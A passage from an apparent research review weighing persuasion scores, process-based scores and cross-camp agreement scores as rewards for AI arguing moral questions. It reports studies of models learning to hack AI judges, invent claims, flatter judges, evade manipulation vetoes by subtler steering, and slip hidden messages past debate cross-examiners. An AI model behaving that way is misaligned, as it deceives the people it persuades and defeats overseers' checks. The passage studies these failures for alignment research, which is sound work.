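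$$\sum_m P(m)\, P(G \mid m) = P(G)$$

Informally, if she expected the evidence to make her more confident on average, she ought to be more confident already.

Nobody who shares an ideal reasoner's starting beliefs can predict which way an argument will move her on average. With real audiences, the average shift can be predicted. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to pick the reply that would shift people furthest. This training would have been pointless if the listeners had been ideal reasoners who shared the researchers' expectations and knew what the model was doing. A predictable average shift therefore suggests that people don't allow enough for how an advocate selects its material.

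Predictable changes of mind don't prove manipulation, though. A doctor who knows that a treatment works can predict which way an uninformed patient will move, because the two start with different beliefs. Real people, unlike an ideal reasoner, also haven't thought through everything that follows from what they know, so someone who points out an inconsistency in their moral views may move them predictably without tricking them. Movement towards whichever side the persuader argues is more suspicious. Suppose one chatbot shifted an audience 10 points in favour of assisted dying, another shifted a similar audience 10 points against it, and this pattern held across many questions. Those audiences would have to be repeatedly underestimating what a skilled advocate can do.

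### Choosing among true statements

In a debate, an opponent can check the evidence, and the judge may well reach the right verdict. But *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a debater can still choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In the paper's example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It can do this honestly, but it picks evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge was not asked to decide.

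They prove their result for a mathematical form of debate in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and a cross-examiner can challenge any of them. The debater nudges every report up or down by a small amount $\Delta$, depending on the hidden message. The cross-examiner catches large nudges, but if $\Delta$ is small enough, no single report is wrong enough to lose a challenge, so the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. Over $T$ rounds, the amount the transcript reveals about the hidden message still grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$ before levelling off.

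As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also propose letting the cross-examiner challenge the average error over the last $W$ reports. This exposes steady nudges roughly $\sqrt{W}$ times smaller than before, but it requires more checking. An honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose nudges exceed the new limit wins less than 1% of the time.

The proof concerns how much information a transcript carries, not what a person would come to believe after reading it. But human debaters have the same freedom. A debater arguing for assisted dying could tell only true stories about patients and choose each one so that the audience also came to distrust religious hospitals. The remedy would be harder to apply there because it needs a standard for measuring slant. Holland and colleagues use human judgment as that standard, and in a moral dispute people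 disagree about what a fair selection of stories would be.

### Why moral questions are the hardest case

If a chatbot talks someone into a wrong view of assisted dying, they may never find out, because no later fact exposes the mistake. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with AI assistants that were either always right or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%. Nobody can supply this feedback on contested moral questions, so an AI may keep its credibility despite a long record of bad moral arguments.

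Developers lack this feedback too, so they can't estimate how much of a high score comes from the arguments' quality and how much from exploitation, or even which contributed more.

Carro and colleagues' debates on moral dilemmas and other contentious questions show how hard it is to find a substitute for an answer key. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand, which fits the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth. But when another AI compared arguments by the same model for both sides, it rated the ones against the model's own view as better. So the win rate and the quality ratings pointed in opposite directions, and there was no correct answer to show which deserved more trust. (Both judges were AI models, so people might have responded differently.)

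The researchers also told models about a judge who disagreed with them, then let the models choose a side. The models tended to choose the judge's side. Unlike a win rate, a conversion rate would not reward this flattery.

### How far the replies go

Supporters of persuasion scores answer that an opponent can expose tricks. Ngo accepted Yudkowsky's argument and cited it as one reason he favoured debate. He hoped debate would let people reliably judge more complex arguments than they otherwise could. He expected debate to fail at some point too, but hoped it would first help researchers find a better way to make AI safe.

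Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought this wouldn't work for moral questions. Ngo had compared debate to the board game Go, where a novice can find out who was winning in a given position by watching two very strong players play a single game from it. Steiner pointed out that Go has fixed rules and an agreed way of scoring, so the players only have to search. In a moral debate, the judges have to supply the rules by recognising good arguments. If the judges have weaknesses, the debaters' search will find them. Someone could try to correct those weaknesses first, but then the correction would matter much more than the debate. A third commenter suggested that judges assess one small step at a time without seeing the rest, as they could with a mathematical proof. But it isn't obvious how to divide the judgment that one person's freedom outweighs another's safety into such steps.

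*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tricks still work when an opponent is present. Each of 369 people read a debate between two AIs about a detective story and decided which suspect was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a technique such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Only 30% of the people who read these debates could say which side had used the technique. Those who could were less likely to believe that side (48% against 63%), so exposing a trick probably helps when the judge notices.

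The experiment's design put debate at a disadvantage, however. Liu and colleagues kept the opponent's speeches the same whether or not the other side used a technique, so the opponent could not point it out. They also told the AIs to use the techniques, so the results can't show whether training would produce them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate does help people in some settings. A good opponent would probably reduce exploitation considerably where it could prove that something was a trick, but it would have trouble proving this about an appeal to guilt that half the audience considers justified.

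Listeners also have some resistance to manipulation, which lowers the variance of exploitation in the selection model. If that variance fell from 3 to 1, the expected quality of an argument scoring 4 would double from 1 to 2, but half the score would still be exploitation. Jones and colleagues found less resistance than supporters might hope for. Arguing for the truth gave the persuader an advantage only when participants were already very confident of their answers, and the tactic most closely associated with success was flattery. Participants who enjoy thinking hard resisted best, so a developer could reduce the problem somewhat by choosing listeners like them.

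Supporters can also say that critics are blaming persuasion scores for a fault in all human feedback. Yudkowsky's imaginary operator was rating sentences for usefulness, not for whether they changed anyone's mind. AI judges have the same fault. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems, using another model's approval as the reward. In one case, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Wang could tell the larger judge was better because the problems had known answers, but nobody can rank judges of moral arguments that way.

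This reply rebuts the claim that replacing persuasion scores with ordinary approval ratings would solve the problem, but it doesn't show that the two are equally risky. A rater can approve of an answer that doesn't change her views, but a persuasion score rewards only answers that do, so it selects more directly for whatever changes people's minds. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rewarded for shifting an AI juror's beliefs came to invent more than four times as many claims per case.

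## The case for counting only changes that come about fairly

Advocates of a process-based score agree with supporters that a changed mind can be evidence of a good argument, and with critics that it often isn't. They would count a change only if it came about fairly, so they have to say what fairness requires and how to check for it.

### Deliberative polls as a standard

People who disagree about who should win an election can still agree on how to count the votes. Hewitt and colleagues hope people can similarly agree on which changes of mind are fair. They worry that chatbots might tilt political support towards one side, move people's views without regard to the truth, or weaken people's ability to form their own views. They propose deliberative polling as a standard because they think it addresses all three concerns well.

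Proponents argue that this rule addresses political tilt because people can accept the procedure without agreeing on the outcome. Nobody has to decide in advance which way opinion on assisted dying, for example, should move. One camp may still move further than the other, but talking with people who disagree with you isn't peculiar to any political group in a liberal democracy. The camp that loses ground therefore has little reason to call the procedure biased.

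Their argument about truth is that participants learn by meeting people with opposing views and questioning a balanced selection of experts, so they are likely to come across facts and considerations they would otherwise have missed. This helps less with moral questions than with policy, because no expert can settle how much a patient's freedom should count.

Hewitt and colleagues claim only that it is plausible that participants form their own views, changing their minds mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse. The two surveys can't show whether someone was convinced or just gave in to a forceful neighbour at the table. The other two reasons partly depend on this one, since what participants learned matters little if something else changed their minds.

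In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, six chatbots moved Americans' views in broadly the same direction as earlier polls had, though perhaps by very different means. To judge those means, we need an account of which kinds of influence are harmful in themselves.

### Harm in the mechanism

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, which comes from what people end up believing or doing, from process harm, which comes from the way they were influenced. Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm, for example if someone follows good diet advice and develops an eating disorder. Only manipulation causes process harm. Manipulation may bypass people's reason by influencing them without their awareness, or work against it by stirring up an emotion that they notice but that conflicts with their considered judgment.

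Of their five reasons for focusing on process, the most relevant to moral questions is that people agree more about process than about outcomes. Persuading people to count calories helps some and harms others who are already underweight, whereas almost everyone objects to manipulation. On assisted dying, people disagree even more about outcomes, because each side regards the other's success as harmful. The other four reasons are more practical. Chatbots can adjust their tactics during a long conversation, outcomes have too many causes to control easily, companies had mostly neglected process, and manipulated people tend to make worse choices.

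El-Sayed and colleagues then rank the mechanisms of persuasion by their risk of process harm. They put deception and manipulative strategies, such as fearmongering and scapegoating, at the top. Building rapport, seeming human and arranging the choices people see, which includes cherry-picking facts, are in the middle, and personalisation is at the bottom. A chatbot can tell a hurried traveller that the train is faster and an environmentally minded one that it pollutes less, and both get a reason they can assess. Whether an argument is fair also depends on who hears it. Their definition counts a sound argument as disguised manipulation if it uses jargon the listener can't follow.

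A developer could build the score directly on this list by having another model count the manipulative cues in a conversation and deduct points for them. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight such cues in conversations about public policy. When they gave a model a hidden goal and told it to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% when they gave it the same goal without that instruction. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with fewer changes of belief, and disparaging other groups with more, though the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

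This result is mildly reassuring, since the cruder kinds of manipulation may not work especially well. But it also means that a persuasion score alone could not have identified the more manipulative version. Counting cues could have, but it doesn't measure whether the arguments were good, and it misses every trick that isn't on the list.

### What each condition would catch

A process-based score can instead set conditions that a change of mind must meet to count. The most familiar condition is that the persuader face an equally able opponent, who should catch any flaw a person can point out, such as an invented statistic or a conclusion that doesn't follow. Such an opponent may be hard to find. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that pitted AI against people chosen for their persuasive skill or professional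 experience and given strong incentives to succeed. If AI beats such people, a human opponent could lose even with the better case, so the opponent may have to be another AI.

The speaking order must also be fair to the opponent. When the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments spoke one after the other, the AI judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. Even a perfectly matched opponent won't expose tricks that both sides rely on. If both sides frighten the audience, for example, neither gains much by explaining how fear affects judgment.

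Checking claims for accuracy catches fabrication but misses the slanted selection of true statements that worried Holland and colleagues. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the AI arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points in each of three experiments.

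Another condition is to measure belief again after a rebuttal. In the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, the AI raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it, so the immediate shifts were almost no help in telling which side was right. After a second conversation corrected the false claims made in favour of the theory, belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. In a later experiment, the effect of arguing against the theories persisted after correction.

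Measuring people's views after a rebuttal should therefore detect changes that depend on a refutable claim. But the experiment made this easier than a moral dispute would, because the researchers knew which claims were false and told participants that the AI had misled them. In a dispute over assisted dying, the rebuttal would just be the other side's case, and it might succeed because it was itself manipulative. This method also misses feelings that remain after people reject the reasons for them. Someone may accept that a story about a cruel hospital was unusual and still distrust hospitals.

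Asking people again after a month should catch changes that came from a passing emotion or a wish to please the chatbot. It won't catch changes caused by a deception that nobody has exposed, since people who still believe it have no reason to change back. It can also miss good arguments, because people forget some of them and others take much longer than a month to have an effect, as Kumar and May's comparison with avocado seeds suggests.

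A mixed audience makes it harder to succeed by flattering one group or mocking another. Researchers would have to report the groups separately, though, because an average shift of 4 points could mean 8 points among secular people and none among religious ones. A chatbot that can tell who it is talking to could still succeed by using a different trick on each group. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation as a low risk in itself but warn that it makes manipulation more effective. It is also unclear how mixed the audience must be. Akbulut and colleagues compared India with Britain and the United States on how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them, and found a significant difference in 22 of 24 comparisons.

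Finally, researchers can have the same system argue both sides. Flattery, a confident tone and sheer quantity of facts should help either side about equally, so comparing the two removes much of their effect. It doesn't remove the effect of tricks that only one side can use, such as playing on the fear of dying in pain. Nor does using the same system guarantee equal effort. Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for the side they already favour. In an extreme case, from the last of Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it. That is welcome with a conspiracy theory, but on a moral question the same behaviour would make one side's case look weaker than it is.

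A further condition would be to tell people what the speaker is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved them 12.6 points with no notice and 13.1 points with a label identifying the content as AI-generated. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including which side to take and to hide its goal.

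Disclosure should detect influence that works only while its purpose is hidden. But the half of the shift that disappeared with disclosure wasn't necessarily manipulation. People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the same chatbot as more manipulative, so some of them may have discounted good reasons along with bad ones. Most people would be suspicious if they learned that a chatbot had been instructed to conceal its aim, and an honest persuader would have no such instructions to disclose.

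### A worked example

Suppose researchers divide 2,000 people with mixed views on assisted dying into two equal groups at random. In both groups, support for legalizing it averages 50 out of 100. An AI argues for legalization to the first group and against it to the second. The same AI then presents the opposite case to each group, with all its claims checked for accuracy. A month later the researchers ask everyone again. These are the average movements towards whichever side each group heard first:

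| Side heard first | At once | After rebuttal | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| For legalization | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Against legalization | 10 | 3 | 1 |

The argument for legalization has a raw score of 12 points and the other has 10, so they look almost equally good. A process-based score that counts only the change remaining after a month gives them 4 and 1. If these scores were used as training rewards, the argument for legalization would receive a fifth more than the other under the raw score, but four times as much under the process-based one.

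The ratio of four to one is fragile, however. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between the sides is

$$25 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000}} \approx 1.1$$

The initial gap of 2 points could easily be chance. The later gap of 3 probably isn't, but the 1 point remaining on the side against is too small to distinguish from zero, so the true ratio could be two, four or forty.

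Public opinion might also have drifted during the month. If the news moved everyone 1.5 points towards legalization, then each case moved opinion by 2.5 points in its own direction, which is a tie. To measure that drift, the researchers would need a control group that heard neither case.

The results in the table also depend on which case people heard first. After the rebuttal, both groups had heard both cases, yet support was 56 in the first group and 47 in the second. Averaging the groups cancels out this 9-point gap and gives 51.5, so hearing both sides moved people 1.5 points towards legalization. A month later the groups were at 54 and 49, which again averages 51.5. This is the figure closest to what a deliberative poll would report, and it is much less striking than four to one.

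### Prejudice, briefing materials and gaming

A lasting difference between the sides may reflect a prejudice that the whole audience shares. If the same procedure had been run in 1850 on whether women should vote, the effect of the arguments against might well have survived rebuttal and lasted a month, because those arguments fitted what most listeners, rich and poor, already took for granted. Even a thoroughly mixed audience can share a prejudice if its members all come from the same period and country.

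Carro and colleagues may have seen something like this in their AI judge. It chose the same side of a question in about 78% of repeated consultancies and about 85% of repeated debates, whichever models were arguing. They suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. But the same pattern would appear if one side had the better case, and these questions have no answer key to tell the two explanations apart.

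An advocate can reply, as a supporter of market making would, that the process was meant only to find what people think after proper consideration. That is a reasonable defence of the score as a measurement. But if the score were used as a reward, it would teach a model the considered opinions of a particular audience, and choosing that audience would be a moral decision. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and they note that communitarian or Confucian traditions may not share its idea of desirable influence.

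Somebody also has to choose the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts can't do this from a "view from nowhere". For assisted dying, the experts would have to decide whether to include religious teaching, and whether to open with a patient in pain or one who felt pressured to die. Letting both sides approve the text would remove obvious slant, but someone must first decide who the sides are. The materials also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their benchmark because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. Doing without a briefing wouldn't avoid these choices, since whoever checks the AI's claims or writes the rebuttal makes similar ones.

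The most serious difficulty for training is that a model may learn to meet the conditions without serving their purpose. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes an attempt to keep manipulative conversations out of training by letting another model veto them. The veto often reduced harmful behaviour. But in a task about helping users with bookings, where a model trained on ordinary feedback learned to lie, the model trained with the veto learned subtler ways to steer users away from booking.

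A model can game each condition of a process-based score in a similar way. It can pass an accuracy check by choosing true stories that mislead, and a test after rebuttal by persuading listeners in advance that anyone who disagrees is heartless. The month's delay before each reward would make training very slow, so developers would probably train a second model to predict the lasting change, and the first model could then exploit the second's errors. Human reviewers may not notice, because people can miss manipulation or even rate it favourably, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out.

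Developers could keep some conditions out of the training reward and use them only as tests. For example, they might reward changes of mind that survive a rebuttal, and separately check in a sample of people whether the changes last a month. If the rewarded score kept rising while the lasting effect shrank, they would have a warning of reward hacking without an answer key. This test would miss manipulation whose effects also lasted the month.

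## The case for scoring agreement across camps instead

A process-based score still rewards an AI for changing somebody's mind. Supporters of scoring agreement would instead reward an AI for writing something that opposing camps can each accept, even if everyone who opposed assisted dying still opposes it afterwards.

### Legitimacy when disagreement lasts

The political case for this draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people who reason carefully and in good faith will go on disagreeing about morality and religion as long as they are free to. If he was right, one side may never convince the other, but hospitals still need a rule. Citizens can ask that the rule be legitimate, so that people who wanted a different one still have reason to accept it. Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) explains that such a consensus justifies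 political principles from several moral outlooks without requiring full rational agreement. A Catholic and an atheist might both accept that no doctor should have to assist a death, one because she thinks it is killing and the other because he values freedom of conscience.

The political theorists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek ask for even less, a "meta-consensus" in which people may disagree about the answer but agree on which values are legitimate, which reasons are credible or which options deserve consideration.

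On this view, an AI that serves both camps should not aim to convert people from one to the other. If a chatbot persuaded 60% of a country to legalize assisted dying, the other 40% would have no new reason to accept the law. If a model is scored on approval from both camps, turning people against one of them also does little to raise its score.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for a group to endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. It works like this:

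1. About five people each write a short private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements from the paragraphs, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the best drafts.
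5. The members rank these themselves and write private criticisms of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, runs another simulated election, and lets the members vote again.

The developers trained the predicting model on participants' real rankings and the drafting model on statements that participants had rated highly, so this system already uses group approval as a training reward.

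The election can use the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Because it uses only rankings, nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But if three people out of five prefer "legalize it" to every other draft, that draft wins even if the other two rank it last. The voting rule doesn't protect the minority, so any protection has to come from the drafting and the criticisms. The developers point out in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they could change the rule to favour minorities. One rule tried in a 2022 predecessor chose the statement that would best satisfy the most dissatisfied member.

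The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In 75 of the groups, a sixth person acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. These mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and they got no round of criticism to learn from. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not significantly fairer as summaries or more likely to include the minority's view.

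Participants preferred the statement revised using their criticisms to the original about two thirds of the time. To check that participants weren't just rewarding their own effort, Tessler and colleagues had another set of groups compare revisions that used their criticisms with statements written without them, and the groups still ranked the revisions higher. The criticisms also gave dissenters more influence. In split groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and an analysis of the wording found that the minority's opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one.

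The machine also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split three to two scores 20. This gap widened by about 8 points on average. If one person in the minority of such a group changes sides, the gap goes from 20 to 60, so the average effect is about the same as one such switch in every five groups. In 75 groups whose members read each other's opinions without a mediator, agreement didn't change.

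Some people change sides even though the system doesn't ask them to, and they more often move to the larger side. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%. The researchers found no sign that showing people more statements on the majority's side caused this. In a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

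### The bridging score

Another way to score agreement comes from Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach short corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and X publishes it only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the programme's original name, set out the formula. It predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

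$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean rating, and $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. The viewpoint factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a line between two camps. The program finds the positions that best explain the ratings, without anyone labelling the camps in advance. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product $f_u f_n$ is positive, which raises the predicted rating.

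The score is the note intercept $i_n$, which measures the approval that remains after the program accounts for leniency and shared viewpoint. A rater midway between the camps has an $f_u$ of zero, so the intercept is also how much higher than usual that rater would rate the note.

Suppose 100 people rate two statements about assisted dying. Eighty belong to one camp, with $f_u = 1$, and 20 to the other, with $f_u = -1$. $\mu + i_u$ is 0.2 for everyone.

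| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the larger camp | 95% | 70% |
| Approval in the smaller camp | 5% | 70% |
| Approval overall | 77% | 70% |
| Viewpoint factor $f_n$ | 0.45 | 0 |
| Note intercept $i_n$ | 0.30 | 0.50 |

For statement A, the formula has to satisfy $0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.95$ and $0.2 + i_n - f_n = 0.05$, which gives the values in the table. A is more popular overall, but X requires an intercept of 0.40, so only B passes. Even if everyone in the larger camp approved of A, its intercept would rise only to 0.325.

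The intercept averages the two camps, however, so a statement can pass even if most of one camp dislikes it. A statement with 100% approval in one camp and 40% in the other would also get an intercept of 0.50. Its viewpoint factor would be 0.30, and X rejects notes for this factor only when it is 0.5 or higher.

The real program also penalises large values, and it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoint factors. Where a shared viewpoint could explain a note's approval, the program therefore prefers that explanation, and a note needs approval from varied raters to get a high intercept. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine neutral ratings to every note:

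$$i_n = \bar{r} \times \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

where $k$ is the number of ratings and $\bar{r}$ is the average approval left over. With its viewpoint factor held at zero, statement B would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. An extra favourable rating from a note's own side can even lower its intercept. X publishes only about 9% of notes.

Before adopting the formula, the company published notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. In a December 2021 survey, notes chosen that way made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post, while notes chosen by the formula made them 41% less likely. The company used that survey to pick the formula, so the 41% may be too high, and the formula's result in the next survey was 26%. Still, approval across camps seems to be a useful sign of quality when a note corrects a factual claim.

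Polis, an earlier online consultation tool, works on a similar principle. It sorts participants into clusters by how they vote on each other's statements, then highlights the statements that all the clusters tend to support. The bridging formula can score moral and political statements too. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes using it to score statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, based on whether they agreed with one another's statements. X has let AI systems write notes since July 2025, while people still rate them, so the score already selects among AI-written texts.

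The result depends on which disagreement the program finds. X places everyone on a single line, but Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line. The first divided left from right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line and 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. With a single line, X's formula scores the latter as unpopular, although one camp liked them. Adding the second line wouldn't by itself get them published, since their intercepts stayed low. Assisted dying could divide religious from secular people, and also people who trust doctors from people who don't, so somebody would have to decide which of these divisions a statement must bridge.

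### Vague wording and shared mistakes

"The law should respect personal freedom and protect vulnerable people" would probably score very well under either system. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying could both sign it, and it doesn't say whether doctors may help anyone die. If a model is trained on an agreement score, vagueness may be the easiest way to score well, which is less sinister than manipulation but still reward hacking.

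The Habermas Machine's developers share this worry, and warn in their essay that seeking endorsement from large groups could produce short, bland statements, even though the ones for groups of five were informative. One of their remedies is to build agreement in stages. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the statement at each stage, which would make it easier to check where a statement came from. But a statement that has been through three rounds of compromise could easily be blander than one that has been through only one.

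Their better reply is that a statement can report disagreement. Both camps could endorse "We agree that nobody should feel pressured to die, but we disagree about whether safeguards can prevent it" as an accurate account of their positions, and a legislature would know from it what to investigate. But a developer who wanted such statements would have to reward precision as well as approval, and some precise statements will lose votes.

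Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine has to produce an agreed text, so a group can't conclude that its positions are irreconcilable. He adds that this misreads Habermas, who thought people should be open to agreement but did not make it the goal of discussion. The developers allow statements of disagreement, which answers much of the first point but not his complaint that participants never argue with each other. They write alone and the machine combines what they wrote, so nobody has to defend a reason to someone who rejects it. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf to save them time.

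Agreement can also preserve a mistake that both camps make. Tessler and colleagues concede that the machine doesn't check facts and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They reply that every democratic process has this weakness, and that organisers can bring in expert testimony, as citizens' assemblies do. Testimony helps less when the mistake is moral. Meat-eaters from the left and the right might agree on a statement about farming, for example, but the animals it affects can't take part in the process.

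Palomo Hernández makes a related point about the choice of questions. The developers had a language model generate questions likely to divide people, then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Looking for existing divisions misses beliefs that nearly everyone shares, and the worst errors may be among them. As he acknowledges, participants could choose the questions themselves, but they too might not think to question something they all believe.

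### Reformers who begin as a minority

Early arguments for abolishing slavery would have scored very low on agreement across camps. Suppose 5% of a population supports abolition and an argument raises this to 8%. The argument would get some credit under a persuasion score for its net swing of +3 points, but almost none under an agreement score, because the other 92% still reject it. A proposal to treat slaves a little less cruelly would get a far higher agreement score, so a model trained on that score would learn to write such proposals instead of arguments for abolition.

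The Habermas Machine gives extra weight to dissenters, but this helps only if the group includes one. If 2% of people hold a view, only about one in ten random groups of five will include anyone who holds it. Building agreement in stages makes this worse, because a view that drops out in the first stage never reaches the second.

The version of Community Notes that Wojcik and colleagues describe first gave notes provisional labels, then discarded raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time. This was meant to exclude careless or malicious raters, but it could also exclude raters who were right before everyone else.

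Defenders can reply that an agreement score would also have held back minorities with terrible ideas, whereas a persuasion score would have helped them as readily as abolitionists. They can also argue that the score need only govern what an AI says on behalf of everyone. Reformers could still argue in their own names, and the score would change once they had won people over. This is a good defence of using the score to write a joint statement. It is weaker if millions of people take their moral questions to models trained on the score, because the models would keep repeating the present compromise to the people reformers need to reach.

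*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) proposes weighting Community Notes raters by their demonstrated reliability instead of their agreement with others, so that they aren't penalized for dissenting. For a factual note, that could protect a rater who was right before most others were. But applying the method to slavery in 1780 would have required someone to know already which raters were reliable.

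## Whether changed minds follow the truth when the answer is known

Researchers can check whether a persuasion score favours the true side of a dispute about face masks, because the answer is known, but nobody can check directly whether it favours the better arguments about assisted dying. Questions with known answers are therefore the natural first test. They should also be the easier case, since a false claim may contradict something the listener already knows and an opponent can often prove it wrong. If a score rewarded falsehood as readily as truth even on these questions, there would be little reason to trust it on moral ones.

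Some experiments measure accuracy, the share of people who hold the right answer after hearing the arguments. Others measure the truth advantage, how much further people move when a persuader argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. The truth advantage matters more for a persuasion score, because the score rewards movement. Accuracy can fall even when the truth has an advantage. If 90 of 100 people start out right, a persuader who converts half of those who are wrong and a fifth of those who are right will correct 5 and mislead 18.

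### Debates about stories the judge had not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly student debaters to argue over questions about science-fiction stories. The judges had not read the stories, but the debaters could show them short quotations. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst-case version of ordinary training on human ratings, where a rater can't check what the expert tells her.

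In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, while in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. More skilled speakers should therefore make judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. When GPT-4 was the speaker, however, judges were equally accurate in both formats.

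A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find an advantage for debate when the debaters were AIs. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

Khan and colleagues also came close to using a persuasion score. Their models wrote up to 16 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the one it expected the judge to find most convincing. As debaters became more persuasive, AI judges got more answers right, because the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. As consultants, who argue without an opponent, became more persuasive, the judges got fewer right. These results directly support using the score when each argument faces an opponent.

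The set-up favoured the honest debater, though. A program checked every quotation against the story and told the judge which ones were genuine, so a dishonest debater could not pass off invented quotations as real. The judges also had no prior opinions about the characters, because they had never heard of them.

### Judges who already had an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes an experiment with 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued both sides of a claim in debates and one side in consultancies, citing sources, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds.

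Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about 7 points from debate. After consultancy, mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate led consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges, but about half of that lead arose because the lone consultants made these judges less accurate. Debate's 4.7-point lead among sceptics could be chance.

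The researchers also reported how often judges switched, which comes close to giving a conversion rate for each side:

| Judge's confidence at the start | Wrong judges who became right: debate | Wrong judges who became right: consultancy | Right judges who became wrong: debate | Right judges who became wrong: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Moderate | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
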